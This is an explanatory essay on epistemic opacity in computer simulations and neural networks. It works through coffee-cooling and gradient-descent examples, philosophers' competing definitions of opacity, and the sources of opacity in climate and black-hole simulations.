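# Epistemic opacity: the black-box problem in computer simulations and learning machines

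## Black boxes, simulations and learning machines

A process is epistemically opaque when the people who rely on it have difficulty knowing or understanding it, though philosophers still dispute the exact definition. Philosophers of science developed the idea by studying computer simulations, such as those used to forecast storms and model the formation of galaxies. Most discussion now concerns neural networks, the trained systems behind chatbots and image recognition. In both cases, people cannot fully explain how a result that matters to them came about.

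Such a machine is commonly called a black box, meaning a system that an observer knows only by its inputs and outputs. The phrase goes back to radar research in the Second World War, when engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) housed amplifiers and filters in black-speckled cases. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described a very small example, a program he had set up on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. Part of the difficulty is common to all black boxes. Many different mechanisms can produce the same record of inputs and outputs, so an observer cannot tell from the record alone which mechanism is inside.

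Turing could read the program, so it was a black box only to the people typing in numbers. Whether something is a black box therefore depends on who is looking and what they have access to. Neural networks complicate this, because the engineers who train one can print out every number in it and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer.

### From equations to output

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) defines a computer simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that uses step-by-step methods to explore the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model. A simulation of a cup of coffee cooling on a desk is enough to show these steps.

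The modeller starts with an equation. Suppose that coffee cools at a rate proportional to the gap between its own temperature and the room's: dT/dt = −k(T − R), where T is the temperature of the coffee, R that of the room, and k a constant for how readily the cup loses heat. This equation holds at every instant, and a digital computer cannot work through a continuum of instants. So the modeller divides time into small steps and treats the rate of cooling as constant within each one, a move called discretisation. The equation then becomes a recipe:

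new temperature = old temperature − k × (old temperature − R) × length of the step

Next, a programmer writes the recipe in a programming language, and a compiler translates it into instructions for a particular machine. The machine then applies the recipe repeatedly, each time starting from the number it has just produced. If the coffee starts at 80 degrees, the room is at 20, k is 0.1 per minute and each step is one minute, the first three results are 74, 68.6 and 63.7, and after ten minutes the program prints 40.9.

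The coffee equation has an exact solution, which gives 42.1 degrees after ten minutes, so the simulation is off by a little over one degree. With half-minute steps the simulation gives 41.5, and the error is about half as large. Scientists often use simulation because their equations have no exact solution that anyone can write down, and then they have no exact figure to compare the result with. A weather model divides space as well as time. Each cell of a grid has its own pressure, temperature and wind, and the program updates all of them at every step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same algorithm can give different results in another programming language, with another compiler or on another computer.

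People still have to interpret the number a simulation produces. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) uses a climate model to distinguish between output, outcome and result. The output is the number itself, such as 0.44. The outcome is what that number means in the modelled world, namely that the average sea level rises by 0.44 metres over some period. The result is what scientists then conclude about the real sea. A person might follow the arithmetic perfectly and still have no good reason to accept the result, because the model may be a poor one.

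Agent-based simulations have no equation for the system as a whole. The programmer gives each individual local rules and lets the individuals interact. The best-known case is the segregation model that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971, in which individuals, represented by squares of two colours on a chessboard, have preferences about the colour of their neighbours. Even mild preferences produced fully segregated boards after several rounds, although Schelling had chosen every rule and none of them called for segregation.

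### From data to weights

A neural network is a function made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes the sum through a fixed function and sends the result on to other units. Engineers decide how many units there are and how they connect, but training sets the weights, which usually start out random.

Training needs data, such as photographs of skin, each labelled with a doctor's diagnosis. It also needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. For a language model, the data are text, and the loss is higher when the network gave a lower probability to the word that came next. At the start of training, the outputs are useless and the loss is high.

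The computer then works out, for every weight, the slope of the loss: how fast the loss would rise or fall if that one weight went up slightly and all the others stayed put. It changes each weight by the update rule:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

The learning rate is a small positive number that the engineers choose. The rule lowers the weight when the slope is positive, because a larger weight would mean more error, and raises it when the slope is negative.

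Suppose a network has a single weight and outputs that weight times the input. It is trained on one example, in which the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, and the loss is the square of the error. If the weight starts at 1, the output is 2, the loss is 16 and the slope of the loss is −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight rises to 1.8 and the loss drops to 5.76. After another round the weight is 2.28 and the loss is about 2.1, and further rounds bring the weight closer to 3.

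In this toy case, it is easy to see that training has found the rule "multiply by three". But large networks have billions of weights that all change together, and the slope for each weight depends on the current values of the others. The update rule changes the weights only to lower the loss, so it doesn't require any weight or unit to represent something people have a name for.

The two kinds of machine differ mainly in whether a person wrote the steps they follow. Someone put each line of the coffee program there for a reason, and a reader can ask what the reason was. People also wrote the program that trains a network and chose the network's data, loss and layout, but nobody wrote the function that turns a photograph into a diagnosis. The training program found that function by searching through possible weights until the error was low enough.

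Large simulations are opaque too, because they combine the work of many experts and perform far more arithmetic than anyone could follow, even if there are good reasons for each line of code. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists mostly build simulations where they have an established theory to start from, and often turn to machine learning where they do not know the causal relationships. Some climate scientists combine the two, training neural networks to stand in for cloud processes that the physical equations of their models cannot represent adequately. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh, who studied several such cases in 2021, doubts that the resulting models are as reliable as those built on physical principles.

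### Verification and validation

People who build simulations check them in two ways. Verification means checking whether the output is close to the true solution of the model's equations, and validation means checking whether the model represents the real system well enough for its purpose. The gap between the coffee program's output of 40.9 and the equation's exact answer of 42.1 is a matter for verification. Whether a real cup obeys the equation is a matter for validation. A real cup also loses heat by evaporation, which the simple equation does not treat separately, and shorter steps cannot correct that.

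Verification has two parts. Code verification establishes that the program carries out the intended algorithm, and should catch faults such as a mistyped minus sign. Solution verification establishes that the algorithm, correctly coded, gets close to the true solution. Where a special case has an exact solution, modellers compare the output against it. Elsewhere they make the steps and the grid finer and check whether the output settles, and how quickly, as it did when the coffee steps went from a minute to half a minute. Software engineers use "verify" in a related sense, to mean showing that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must do.

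Validation mostly means comparing a simulation's output with observations. But people often run simulations where observations are scarce, so they may have to test parts of the model against separate experiments instead.

The division between verification and validation has critics. Naomi Oreskes and colleagues objected in 1994 that validity is a property of logical arguments, and that applying the word to simulations invites overconfidence. The philosopher of science Eric Winsberg makes a more damaging objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. He argues that modellers rarely choose the equations they think truest. They compromise between what describes the phenomenon and what a computer can handle, and sometimes choose equations partly because they cancel errors introduced by discretisation. If such a simulation matches the data, the match is evidence for the equations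 and the numerical methods together, and it is hard to say what it would mean to have verified and validated them separately. This seems right for complicated models, but verification and validation are still different questions, and answering one does not settle the other.

Neural networks don't fit this scheme well. A network that sorts photographs of skin has no model equations whose solution it should approximate. Such networks are trained partly because nobody can specify precisely what a melanoma looks like.

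### Why people cannot see in

The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), gave three reasons why people cannot see into a machine-learning system. First, a company or state may keep the workings secret, perhaps to protect a product or to stop people gaming the system. Second, most people lack the technical training to read code. Third, the system may be too large, and too unlike human reasoning, for even a specialist with full access to follow. Courts and regulators can do something about secrecy, and education or a hired specialist can make up for missing skills, but these remedies do not solve the third problem, which is the kind of opacity philosophers mostly have in mind.

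Size alone does not make a computation epistemically opaque. The hard case is a computation in which nobody could check every step. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, an essay on the history of the idea, describes the mathematical tables that Gaspard de Prony organised during the French Revolution. Scores of human computers each did a small piece of arithmetic without needing to understand the rest. The project as a whole was still transparent, because a master mathematician could in principle check every step. Charles Babbage later used this arrangement as a template for his calculating engine.

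People worried about opacity long before simulations and learning machines took their present form. Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", and contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment. Ten years later, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), described checkers programs that adjusted their own strategy from the record of past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener feared that a machine may work so much faster than people can follow that they understand what it is doing only when it is too late to step in. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, extended the worry to software that does not learn. The chapter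 *Science and the Compulsive Programmer* in his *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) portrays programmers whose computing centres cannot do without them, because only they, "if anyone", understand the structure of what they wrote. Paul Humphreys brought the problem into the philosophy of science in 2004. In a passage Beisbart quotes, he observed that most steps in many simulations are "not open to direct inspection and verification". Humphreys traced this to the need for speed. A person could in principle examine each step if the computation were slowed down enough, but then the computer would be of no use. He concluded that computational science has to stop insisting on transparency.

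Opacity may make it harder to predict what a machine will do, trace an output to its causes, check that the output is correct, and hold someone responsible for any harm. These difficulties do not always occur together. Turing thought that a teacher largely ignorant of what happens inside a learning machine might still predict its behaviour to some extent. Conversely, *What computers shouldn't do*, a set of University of St Andrews lecture slides on Weizenbaum, points out that someone may know how the chess computer Deep Blue works without knowing why it made a particular move against Garry Kasparov. A long record of correct answers can give some support to a result whose individual steps no one can check. Holding someone responsible seems to depend on the other three abilities, since people are usually blamed for what they could have foreseen or should have checked. Some philosophers fear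 a responsibility gap, in which blame for a harm seems due although no one meets the conditions for bearing it.

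## What it means to call a process opaque

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers and working scientists now accept that computer simulations are epistemically opaque. They agree less about what that means. Some philosophers take it to mean that nobody knows all the steps, some that nobody can check them, and some that nobody understands why the steps led to the result. The definition affects what would count as a remedy. A complete log of the computation would remedy ignorance of the steps, but someone could read the whole log and still not understand why they led to that result.

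### Not knowing the elements

Most of the debate starts from two definitions in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009), which apply to processes of any kind. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at t. It is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

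Ordinary, non-essential opacity is very common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of bookbinding, which is opaque to many people who own books but would stop being so if they took a course in it. The encyclopedia also quotes the philosopher Ramón Alvarado's objection that we learn nothing interesting about a technology by calling it opaque in this sense.

Humphreys made the stronger claim that simulations are essentially opaque to human beings, because no person or group could reproduce the computations in practice. He also thought this opacity was new, since before the 1940s scientists could not automate the route from a theory to its applications in a way that put parts of it completely out of human reach.

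There is no contradiction in the idea of a person who lives for a million years and checks every line, so the impossibility here is not logical. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, considered logical, metaphysical and physical readings of "impossible" and settled on a common-sense one, which covers what humans can do with finite time, space and mental capacity. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), which applies Humphreys's analysis to artificial intelligence, lists the relevant limits as time, money and computing power. Money and computing power fit badly with the word "nature", since a research grant can provide both. The definition therefore separates what people cannot know from what they lack the resources to find out less sharply than it suggests.

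The word "all" matters too. A scientist may be able to check any single computation but not all of them, just as someone could read any book in a national library but not every one. Beisbart calls this global opacity, borrowing the term from the philosopher Cyrille Imbert.

Beisbart's main objection is that Humphreys's definition is unclear. Knowing an element of a computation might mean knowing that a certain addition took place, what it was for, which numbers went in and came out, or that the answer was right. It is also unclear which elements are epistemically relevant. Humphreys wrote only that this depends on the kind of process, and mentioned proofs, where one mathematician may treat a step as part of the justification and another may find it too trivial to include. Beisbart replies that relevance depends on what people are trying to find out. If relevance depended on the interests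 of the agent in question, a process would stop being opaque to anyone who did not care how it worked.

He then poses a dilemma about what counts as an element of the process. A climate simulation that covers 400 years in half-hour steps has about seven million steps, each with many additions and multiplications. If the elements are large, such as the calculation of the model's whole state at a certain date, they are clearly relevant, but scientists can know something about them because their results appear in the output that the scientists examine. The simulation is then not opaque. If the elements are single additions, nobody can know all of them, but it is doubtful that every one is relevant, and ignorance of irrelevant details doesn't make a process opaque. Humphreys himself had remarked that leaving out detail can improve understanding, and had noted a long-standing dispute over whether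 users of a scientific instrument need to know what happens inside it.

This dilemma is weakest in its treatment of small elements. A single addition matters a lot if the machine gets it wrong, because the error may carry into later steps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvarado has similarly argued that opacity matters most when someone is trying to find out how a system fails. Perhaps a small step is relevant simply because the result depends on its being correct.

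### Not being able to check the steps

Durán and Formanek base their definition of opacity on the idea that a process with epistemic elements must be a justification, meaning an argument that leads from premises to a conclusion. They reason that a mere series of events has no such elements. In a simulation, the premises are the model's equations and starting conditions, and the conclusion describes a later state of the model. The epistemically relevant elements are the steps of that argument.

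They then split "knowing" a step into having access to it and being able to survey it. An agent may lack access because the machine produces and discards steps too quickly, or because the agent cannot remember them all. An agent with full access may still be unable to check every step against the rules. They define a process as opaque to anyone who does not have access to all the steps of the justification and cannot survey them.

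The idea of surveying comes from the philosopher of mathematics Thomas Tymoczko, who in 1979 called a proof surveyable if mathematicians can definitively check it by hand. His example of an unsurveyable proof was that of the four-colour theorem, for which a computer had to check more than 1,000 cases. In Durán and Formanek's version, a justification is surveyable if it is finite in length and someone can check it in finite time. Read literally, this excludes almost nothing, since any program that stops has taken a finite number of steps. The definition works only if "finite" means within the time the agent has, and Durán and Formanek do let the amount of time depend on the agent. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, makes the deadline explicit by calling a process opaque when the person responsible for a decision cannot survey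 its steps in time. A doctor with ten minutes might therefore find a program opaque when an auditor with ten months does not.

The agent's existing knowledge also affects what counts as a step. Durán and Formanek imagine someone who understands a computer's circuits and writes a machine-code program for it that only displays "hello world". This person can justify everything that happens during the run, so the run is not opaque to them. They don't need to trace what happens inside each half-adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits, if they already know how half-adders work.

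Beisbart grants that this definition escapes his dilemma, because it applies however one divides up the simulation. Nobody can check even one large piece by hand, and there are too many small pieces to check. But if scientists had to survey every step to be justified in believing a result, they would not be justified in believing most of what their computers produce. Durán and Formanek avoid that conclusion with computational reliabilism, the view that a result is justified if the process behind it yields true results often enough.

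Beisbart still thinks the definition is too narrow. It equates a simulation's opacity with nobody being able to verify it by hand, a problem engineers already knew about. It also leaves out other obstacles, such as the need for expertise from several fields.

Beisbart's most interesting argument is a thought experiment about Susan, a super-scientist who knows every relevant detail of the computations in a simulation and has checked them all. Suppose that a variable v is larger than 1 at some step because, one step earlier, v was larger than 0.8 and two other variables were each larger than 0.1. Susan knows all these values but may not grasp that the earlier ones are the reason for the later one. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one of the computations had gone wrong. In Beisbart's view, she lacks understanding, and checking the computations cannot give it to her.

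The part about reasons is open to doubt. Checking a step means confirming that the new value follows from earlier ones by the program's rule, and someone who has done that has presumably seen what the new value depends on. The part about errors is much stronger. To find out what one wrong value would have led to, Susan would have to redo every later step that depends on it, and having checked the original run would help little.

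### Not understanding why

Beisbart therefore returns to the ordinary meaning of "opaque", which is hard to see through or understand. On his definition, a particular use of a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its outcome arose. A method is opaque to the extent that its typical uses are. The scientists he has in mind have built the simulation and just run it for the first time. They know its variables, its model and how the program implements the model.

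He chose the word "difficult" carefully. Ignorance alone does not make a process opaque, because an agent may not know something it could easily learn. Requiring that knowledge be impossible would be too strong, because then nobody could ever overcome opacity.

Beisbart applies the definition to HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office that couples an atmosphere model to an ocean model once per simulated day. In 2000, Jonathan Gregory and Jason Lowe reported that global-average sea level in HadCM3 rises by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Beisbart asks what it would take to know why the model gave that figure, and finds explanations at three levels.

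At the physical level, the explanation starts from the state of the computer's wires and electrons when the run began and derives the final state of the hardware from the laws of electric circuits. Someone then has to translate that final state into metres of sea level. Nobody could know this explanation, because the outcome depends on tiny details of the machine.

At the computational level, the explanation starts from the numbers in the computer's memory and follows the algorithm, operation by operation, to the final numbers, provided that the hardware did not fail. This explanation also involves too many operations for anyone to know it in detail.

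At the level of the model, the explanation is much shorter. The sea in the model rises by 0.44 metres because the modelled climate began in a certain state, the model's equations govern how its atmosphere and ocean change, and the program solves those equations closely enough. Scientists can know all of this, since they know the starting state and the equations, and verification gives them grounds for thinking that the program solves them properly.

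Beisbart concludes that knowing why the outcome arose is not too difficult. But this knowledge is very limited, because the scientists could have given an explanation of exactly the same form if the model had started from a different state and the program had printed 0.32.

Understanding why something is so takes more than knowing the explanation. Beisbart relies on the philosopher Alison Hills, who lists six abilities that a person needs for such understanding. Anyone who knows the explanation can manage four of them fairly easily, such as following it when someone else gives it and putting it into their own words. The other two are working out how the outcome would differ if the set-up had been slightly different, and working out what difference in the set-up would account for a slightly different outcome.

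People have both abilities with the cooling cup of coffee. Its equation has the exact solution T = R + (T₀ − R)e^(−kt), where T₀ is the starting temperature and t the time. With k at 0.1 per minute, the temperature gap between the coffee and the room shrinks to about 37% of its initial size in ten minutes. So coffee that starts ten degrees hotter is about 3.7 degrees hotter after those ten minutes. To be at 45 degrees after ten minutes in a 20-degree room, the coffee would have to start at about 88 degrees.

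Nobody can reason about HadCM3 like this. If the modellers changed how it represents clouds, they could not work out the new sea-level rise by thinking about the model. Its equations have no usable exact solution, and the approximate calculation is too long for a person to do. Nor could they say what change to the clouds or the starting conditions would have produced a rise of 0.32 metres. Thinking about the computations or the circuits instead would be no easier. For Beisbart, the simulation is opaque because of this difficulty, which is only partly due to the number of steps.

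Climate scientists can, and often do, change the clouds and run the program again. Beisbart replies that another run takes computing time, which they may not have. He cites a measurement in which a low-resolution version of HadCM3 took about four hours of processor time to simulate one month. At that speed, the 110 years from 1990 to 2100 would take 220 days. Faster computers weaken this reply. If the inference is difficult because a second run takes so long, the same simulation becomes less opaque whenever computers get faster.

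His other reply is better. Scientists who run a model many times do get a feel for it, but what they learn is mostly qualitative. They may find that rainfall increases with a certain parameter without being able to say by how much. Beisbart quotes a 2007 paper that supports this. A group of climate scientists had rerun their simulations with altered parameters and found only small changes in global temperature and in how efficiently the ocean takes up heat. They now knew what would happen under other settings, but wrote that the next stage of the work would be to understand why.

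Some philosophers think a scientist and a computer together should count as a single agent. Beisbart leaves open what opacity to that agent would mean.

### Degrees and causes

Difficulty comes in degrees, so opacity in Beisbart's sense does too. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* (2024), argues that opacity in Humphreys's sense also comes in degrees. A process may become less opaque to someone as they learn. It may also be more opaque to one person than to another, and one process may be more opaque than another to the same person. When opacity is essential, the agent's nature limits how far it can be reduced.

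San Pedro treats essential opacity as a special case of ordinary opacity, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows Alvarado in calling it a different kind. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because San Pedro is right that whatever is essentially opaque to someone is also opaque to them in the ordinary sense, at every moment, and Alvarado's point is about the cause. When the obstacle is the agent's nature, a change of circumstances will not help, and every other agent with the same nature faces it too.

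San Pedro uses a pendulum to show how far people can reduce opacity. Its equation of motion is

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

where θ is the angle from the vertical, L the length of the pendulum and g the acceleration due to gravity. Because of the sine, the usual textbook methods do not solve this equation, and San Pedro has a computer approximate the motion. But for small swings, with angles measured in radians, sin θ is almost equal to θ. At 10 degrees the difference is about half a per cent. With θ in place of sin θ, the equation has an exact solution,

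θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t)

where θ₀ is the angle at which someone lets the pendulum go. A person with some calculus can follow the derivation from start to finish. San Pedro concludes that expert knowledge can reduce the opacity of a simulation and occasionally remove it.

He raises the objection that the opacity may only have moved, because the expert knowledge may itself be opaque, but he does not fully settle it. A simpler worry is that the physicist has swapped the original problem for an easier one. At 90 degrees, θ is 57% larger than its sine, so the shortcut is useless there, and the simulation of large swings is as opaque as before.

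San Pedro leaves open how to measure degrees of opacity. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adopts a description of opacity as "the degree of unknown elements in a machine", which suggests counting them. But the count would depend on how finely one divided the machine into elements, and Humphreys's definition has the same problem.

All these accounts explain opacity by the agent's limitations, such as too little skill, time or mental capacity. Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from these limitations or respond to changes in them, so they cannot explain it. He calls such cases agent-neutral and agent-independent. If he is right, better training or more time will not always help, and sometimes the only remedy will be to change the machine.

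A possible case comes from John Symons and Jack Horner, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Most scientific software has more than 100 million possible paths through its code. Symons and Horner argue that ordinary statistics cannot reliably show how errors are spread among those paths, and that testing every path would take far too long. This obstacle comes from the structure of the software, so a cleverer scientist would face it too. But a defender of Humphreys can reply that an agent with enough time would finish the testing. The example therefore supports Alvarado only in part, because the agent's limits still explain some of the opacity.

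### Three test cases

Even a simple process can be opaque under one definition but not another. If a computer adds up a trillion numbers, a person doing one addition a second would need about 32,000 years to check the total, so nobody can survey the justification. Yet the outcome is easy to understand. If one of the numbers had been larger by seven, the total would have been larger by seven.

The Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, is nearly the reverse. It is played on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. On a board of 20 by 20 cells, a run of 50 rounds takes 20,000 cell updates, which a patient person could check by hand in a few days. But that person might have no idea why the final pattern arose, or what would have happened if one cell had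 started out dead. The states and rules are so easy to read that the game is not opaque in the sense that Alvarado and Humphreys proposed for representations in 2017. Beisbart maintains that such simulations are still opaque because people find it so hard to understand how their outcomes arise.

Finally, suppose a lender scores loan applicants with a short, secret formula. The formula is opaque to the applicants but clear to the lender. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), which applies Humphreys's earlier wording to simulations of the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, calls opacity perspectival when it arises only for some users. Beisbart believes his definition fits the people described in Burrell's *How the machine thinks*, who receive a decision with little idea of how or why a machine reached it. But his definition refers to scientists who already know how the method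 works, and the lender's formula would hardly be opaque to them. His account explains well why HadCM3 puzzles the people who built it. A definition that names the agent, as Humphreys's does, is more useful for an applicant who wants to know why a lender refused a loan.

In the table, the agents are humans with ordinary abilities. San Pedro and Alvarado have no row because they qualify the other definitions rather than replace them.

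| Definition | Sum of a trillion numbers | Short run of the Game of Life | Secret credit formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humphreys: opaque | Yes, if every addition is relevant | Not to someone who has worked through it | Yes to the applicant, no to the lender |
| Humphreys: essentially opaque | Yes, if every addition is relevant | No | No |
| Durán and Formanek: no access to the steps and no way to survey them | Yes | Not to someone with a record of the run and time to check it | Yes to the applicant, who has no access; no to the lender |
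| Beisbart: difficult to know and understand why the outcome arose | Hardly | Yes | Hardly |

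## How a computer simulation becomes opaque

A simulation can be opaque even though people wrote every line of its program. It may take more steps than anyone could check, or rely on approximations that scientists have adjusted to fit observations. Its modules may affect one another in ways nobody planned, and it may draw on more fields than one person can master. Large models often have all of these problems, and different problems need different remedies.

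### Too many steps

Unlike the coffee equation, the equations for moving air and water have no general solution formula, so a computer has to work through them step by step. Suppose a modest climate model divides the atmosphere into 200,000 cells and stores five variables for each, such as temperature, pressure, humidity and two components of the wind. It updates them every half hour, and a year has 17,520 half-hours. One simulated year then takes

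200,000 × 5 × 17,520 = 17,520,000,000 updates

A person who checked one update a second without a break would need about 555 years to finish. This estimate is optimistic, because a single update usually involves many additions and multiplications. Checking only a sample could miss a tiny error, which may grow large in models that are sensitive to their starting values.

Greater accuracy makes the problem worse. Halving the width of the cells in both horizontal directions quadruples their number, and smaller cells usually need shorter time steps to keep the calculation stable. If the time steps are also halved, simulating a year takes about 140 billion updates, which would take more than 4,400 years to check at one per second.

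The program also grows when a compiler translates it for the machine. Boge and Grünke (2019), in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, discuss the simulations behind ATLAS, a particle detector at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. About a million lines of code, in several programming languages, can be relevant to simulating a collision and its detection, and translation may turn them into as many as 100 million.

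### Tuned approximations

A cell in a climate model may be many kilometres wide, far too coarse to show a single cloud. Modellers therefore use parametrisation, replacing the cloud processes with a simpler formula based on quantities the grid has, such as the average humidity of a cell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the numbers in such formulas may depend partly on considerations from outside both mathematics and physical theory.

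Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, explains how modellers choose these numbers. They use a parameter to control how much moisture the air takes up, instead of following water vapour molecule by molecule. They adjust this parameter until the whole model produces realistic results, such as the right average cloud cover in the tropics. This adjustment is called tuning. The formulas for clouds typically contain more than two dozen parameters, most of which have no clear physical meaning.

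Modellers judge each value by the output of the whole model, so a value can be wrong for its own process and still improve the total. If a model's clouds reflect three units too little sunlight and its ice reflects three units too much, the total is correct. A scientist who fixes only the ice will make the total wrong by three units, and the improvement will look like a mistake. Lenhard adds that a cloud formula with a better theoretical basis may take years to develop and must then compete with a well-tuned older one.

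Tuning is also common where scientists have strong theories. Density functional theory, which chemists use to approximate the behaviour of electrons in molecules, became accurate enough for chemistry only around 1990, when researchers could include and adjust more parameters. According to Lenhard, these parameters make it hard or impossible to work out why the predictions succeed.

More checking would not remove this kind of opacity. Someone could spend 555 years confirming every update in the climate model and still not know whether it represented clouds correctly or had errors that cancelled out.

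### Coupled and patched modules

Programmers usually divide a large task into modules that they can build and test separately. Lenhard illustrates the advantage with a parable by the economist Herbert Simon about two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. The first adds parts one at a time and loses all the work on an unfinished watch whenever the telephone rings. The second prospers because he first makes small assemblies of ten parts and loses only the current assembly when he is interrupted.

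Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that a climate model can be tested only as a whole, a situation they call confirmation holism. If the output disagrees with the data, scientists cannot trace the error to one module.

They give three reasons. "Fuzzy modularity" means that the modules for different parts of the climate interact continually, so how each one behaves depends on the rest. "Kludging" means patching a program with clumsy code that works up to a point, although nobody fully understands its limits. "Generative entrenchment" means that new models inherit hard-to-change features from older ones. Newman (2015), in *Data Quality Implications of Scientific Software Complexity*, quotes their conclusion that climate models are "analytically impenetrable".

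Lenhard saw kludges in a laboratory where chemical engineers were simulating an absorption column, a large steel structure used for controlled reactions. Their simulation included a commercial software package. They could not see its code, but engineers in the field knew the package was poor. So they changed their own code around the package until the whole simulation behaved as expected in known cases. These changes had no theoretical justification, and someone who later removed them to tidy the code could break the simulation.

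Impenetrability may be too strong a word, though. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, points out that scientists do succeed in diagnosing errors in climate models, and suggests that they have a working knowledge of the models' behavior that they may not be able to put into words. *Fixing High ECS Models* (2022) discusses a harder case, in which advanced models overestimated the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. Finding out why was "no easy task", and whether repairing one module at a time can work is an open question. So the evidence better supports the claim that errors are difficult to locate than the claim that locating them is impossible.

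Physicists did understand one problem between modules, in simulations of particle collisions at CERN. One module calculates the initial collision and another calculates the shower of particles that follows. Both can generate the same final state, so simply joining them would count some events twice. Physicists worked this out from the underlying models and added a procedure that rejects events in the overlap.

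### Expertise spread over many people

Beisbart reports another source of opacity that Cyrille Imbert identified. Experts from different fields often run simulations together, and expertise in one field is not enough to understand the whole simulation. In a climate model, an oceanographer may know the ocean module well but have to take the cloud formulas on trust. Even a fairly short program could have this problem.

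The ATLAS simulations combine models from several parts of physics, some based on theory and others fitted to measurements. Boge and Grünke say that the documentation is usually sloppy, and that so many people have contributed code that a newcomer cannot ask a small group of developers about it. But the documentation is also extensive, with some 70,000 lines of comments for about 250,000 lines of code specific to the ATLAS simulations, as well as manuals and online guides.

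Boge and Grünke think a team can overcome much of this opacity if its members divide the work and put their findings into a form the others can use. Andreas Kaminski and colleagues are more doubtful, because relying on other people and their tools can itself introduce opacity. A good summary of someone else's module helps a physicist use it, but the physicist still has to trust that the summary is right.

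### How much good engineering can remove

Newman (2015), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, argues that large simulations need not be opaque. In his view, their opacity comes from poor development practices, above all poor design. Programmers can find and correct errors in well-structured software without following every possible route through the program, because its components are manageable and fit together cleanly. Early shortcuts create what engineers call technical debt, which later leads to errors and maintenance work.

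As evidence, Newman cites a 2011 study by Li and colleagues of a large commercial system that went through six releases in 17 years. Defects that involved more than one component took over 20 times as many changes to correct as defects within a single component, and were six to eight times more likely to persist from one release to the next. A fifth of the components contained 80% of the multi-component defects.

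These figures are a good reason to keep components separate where possible, but they don't show that a climate model can be divided as cleanly as commercial software. The real ocean and atmosphere constantly affect each other, and Newman accepts that fuzzy boundaries between modules may make a model more realistic but also harder to test.

Durán and Formanek reply to Newman that good engineering creates opacity too. Programmers deliberately hide details that matter at a lower level but not for the task at hand. For example, someone who uses a ready-made sorting routine needs to know its inputs and outputs, but not how it reorders the items. Programmers also usually can't relate their code to the physical events inside the computer. Durán and Formanek conclude that some opacity is unavoidable even in standard practice.

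That is a fair objection to Newman's claim that well-designed software is not opaque, but it only slightly weakens his main point. A programmer who needs the hidden details can often look them up, so the opacity is ordinary rather than essential. Hiding them also makes the rest of the program easier to understand.

Lenhard sees no reason in principle why programmers could not avoid kludges. He thinks kludges appear in practice because programmers face deadlines and changing requirements, and find it quicker to adapt borrowed code than to replace it.

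Good engineering can largely remove only one of the four sources of opacity, the patches between modules, and even then the real interactions between parts of the climate remain. Clear documentation helps specialists rely on each other, but it does not make anyone an expert in every field. Engineers can record how a parameter was tuned without learning anything new about clouds. The number of computational steps stays roughly the same, although Newman may be right that nobody needs to check them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a similar point by Nicole Saam, that processes may be opaque because they are complex and not because the modelling is sloppy.

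### The gas around Sagittarius A*

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, a July 2026 paper by the philosophers Juliusz Doboszewski and Jamee Elder, examines an opaque simulation in detail. The paper is about the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes that has produced images of two black holes, Sagittarius A* at the centre of the Milky Way and M87* in the galaxy M87. To interpret the images, astronomers simulate hot, magnetised gas in the strong gravity around a black hole.

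In 2022 the telescope's scientists compared their simulations of Sagittarius A* with 11 observed facts that a good model should reproduce. Nine concerned properties such as the size and brightness of the source, and two concerned how it varies over time. None of the standard models matched all 11, but two matched the first nine in all versions of the simulation.

The scientists also tried models in which winds from stars supplied the gas, and others in which the disc of gas was tilted relative to the black hole's spin. Six of these models passed all 11 tests at first, but each failed at least one when the scientists analysed longer runs.

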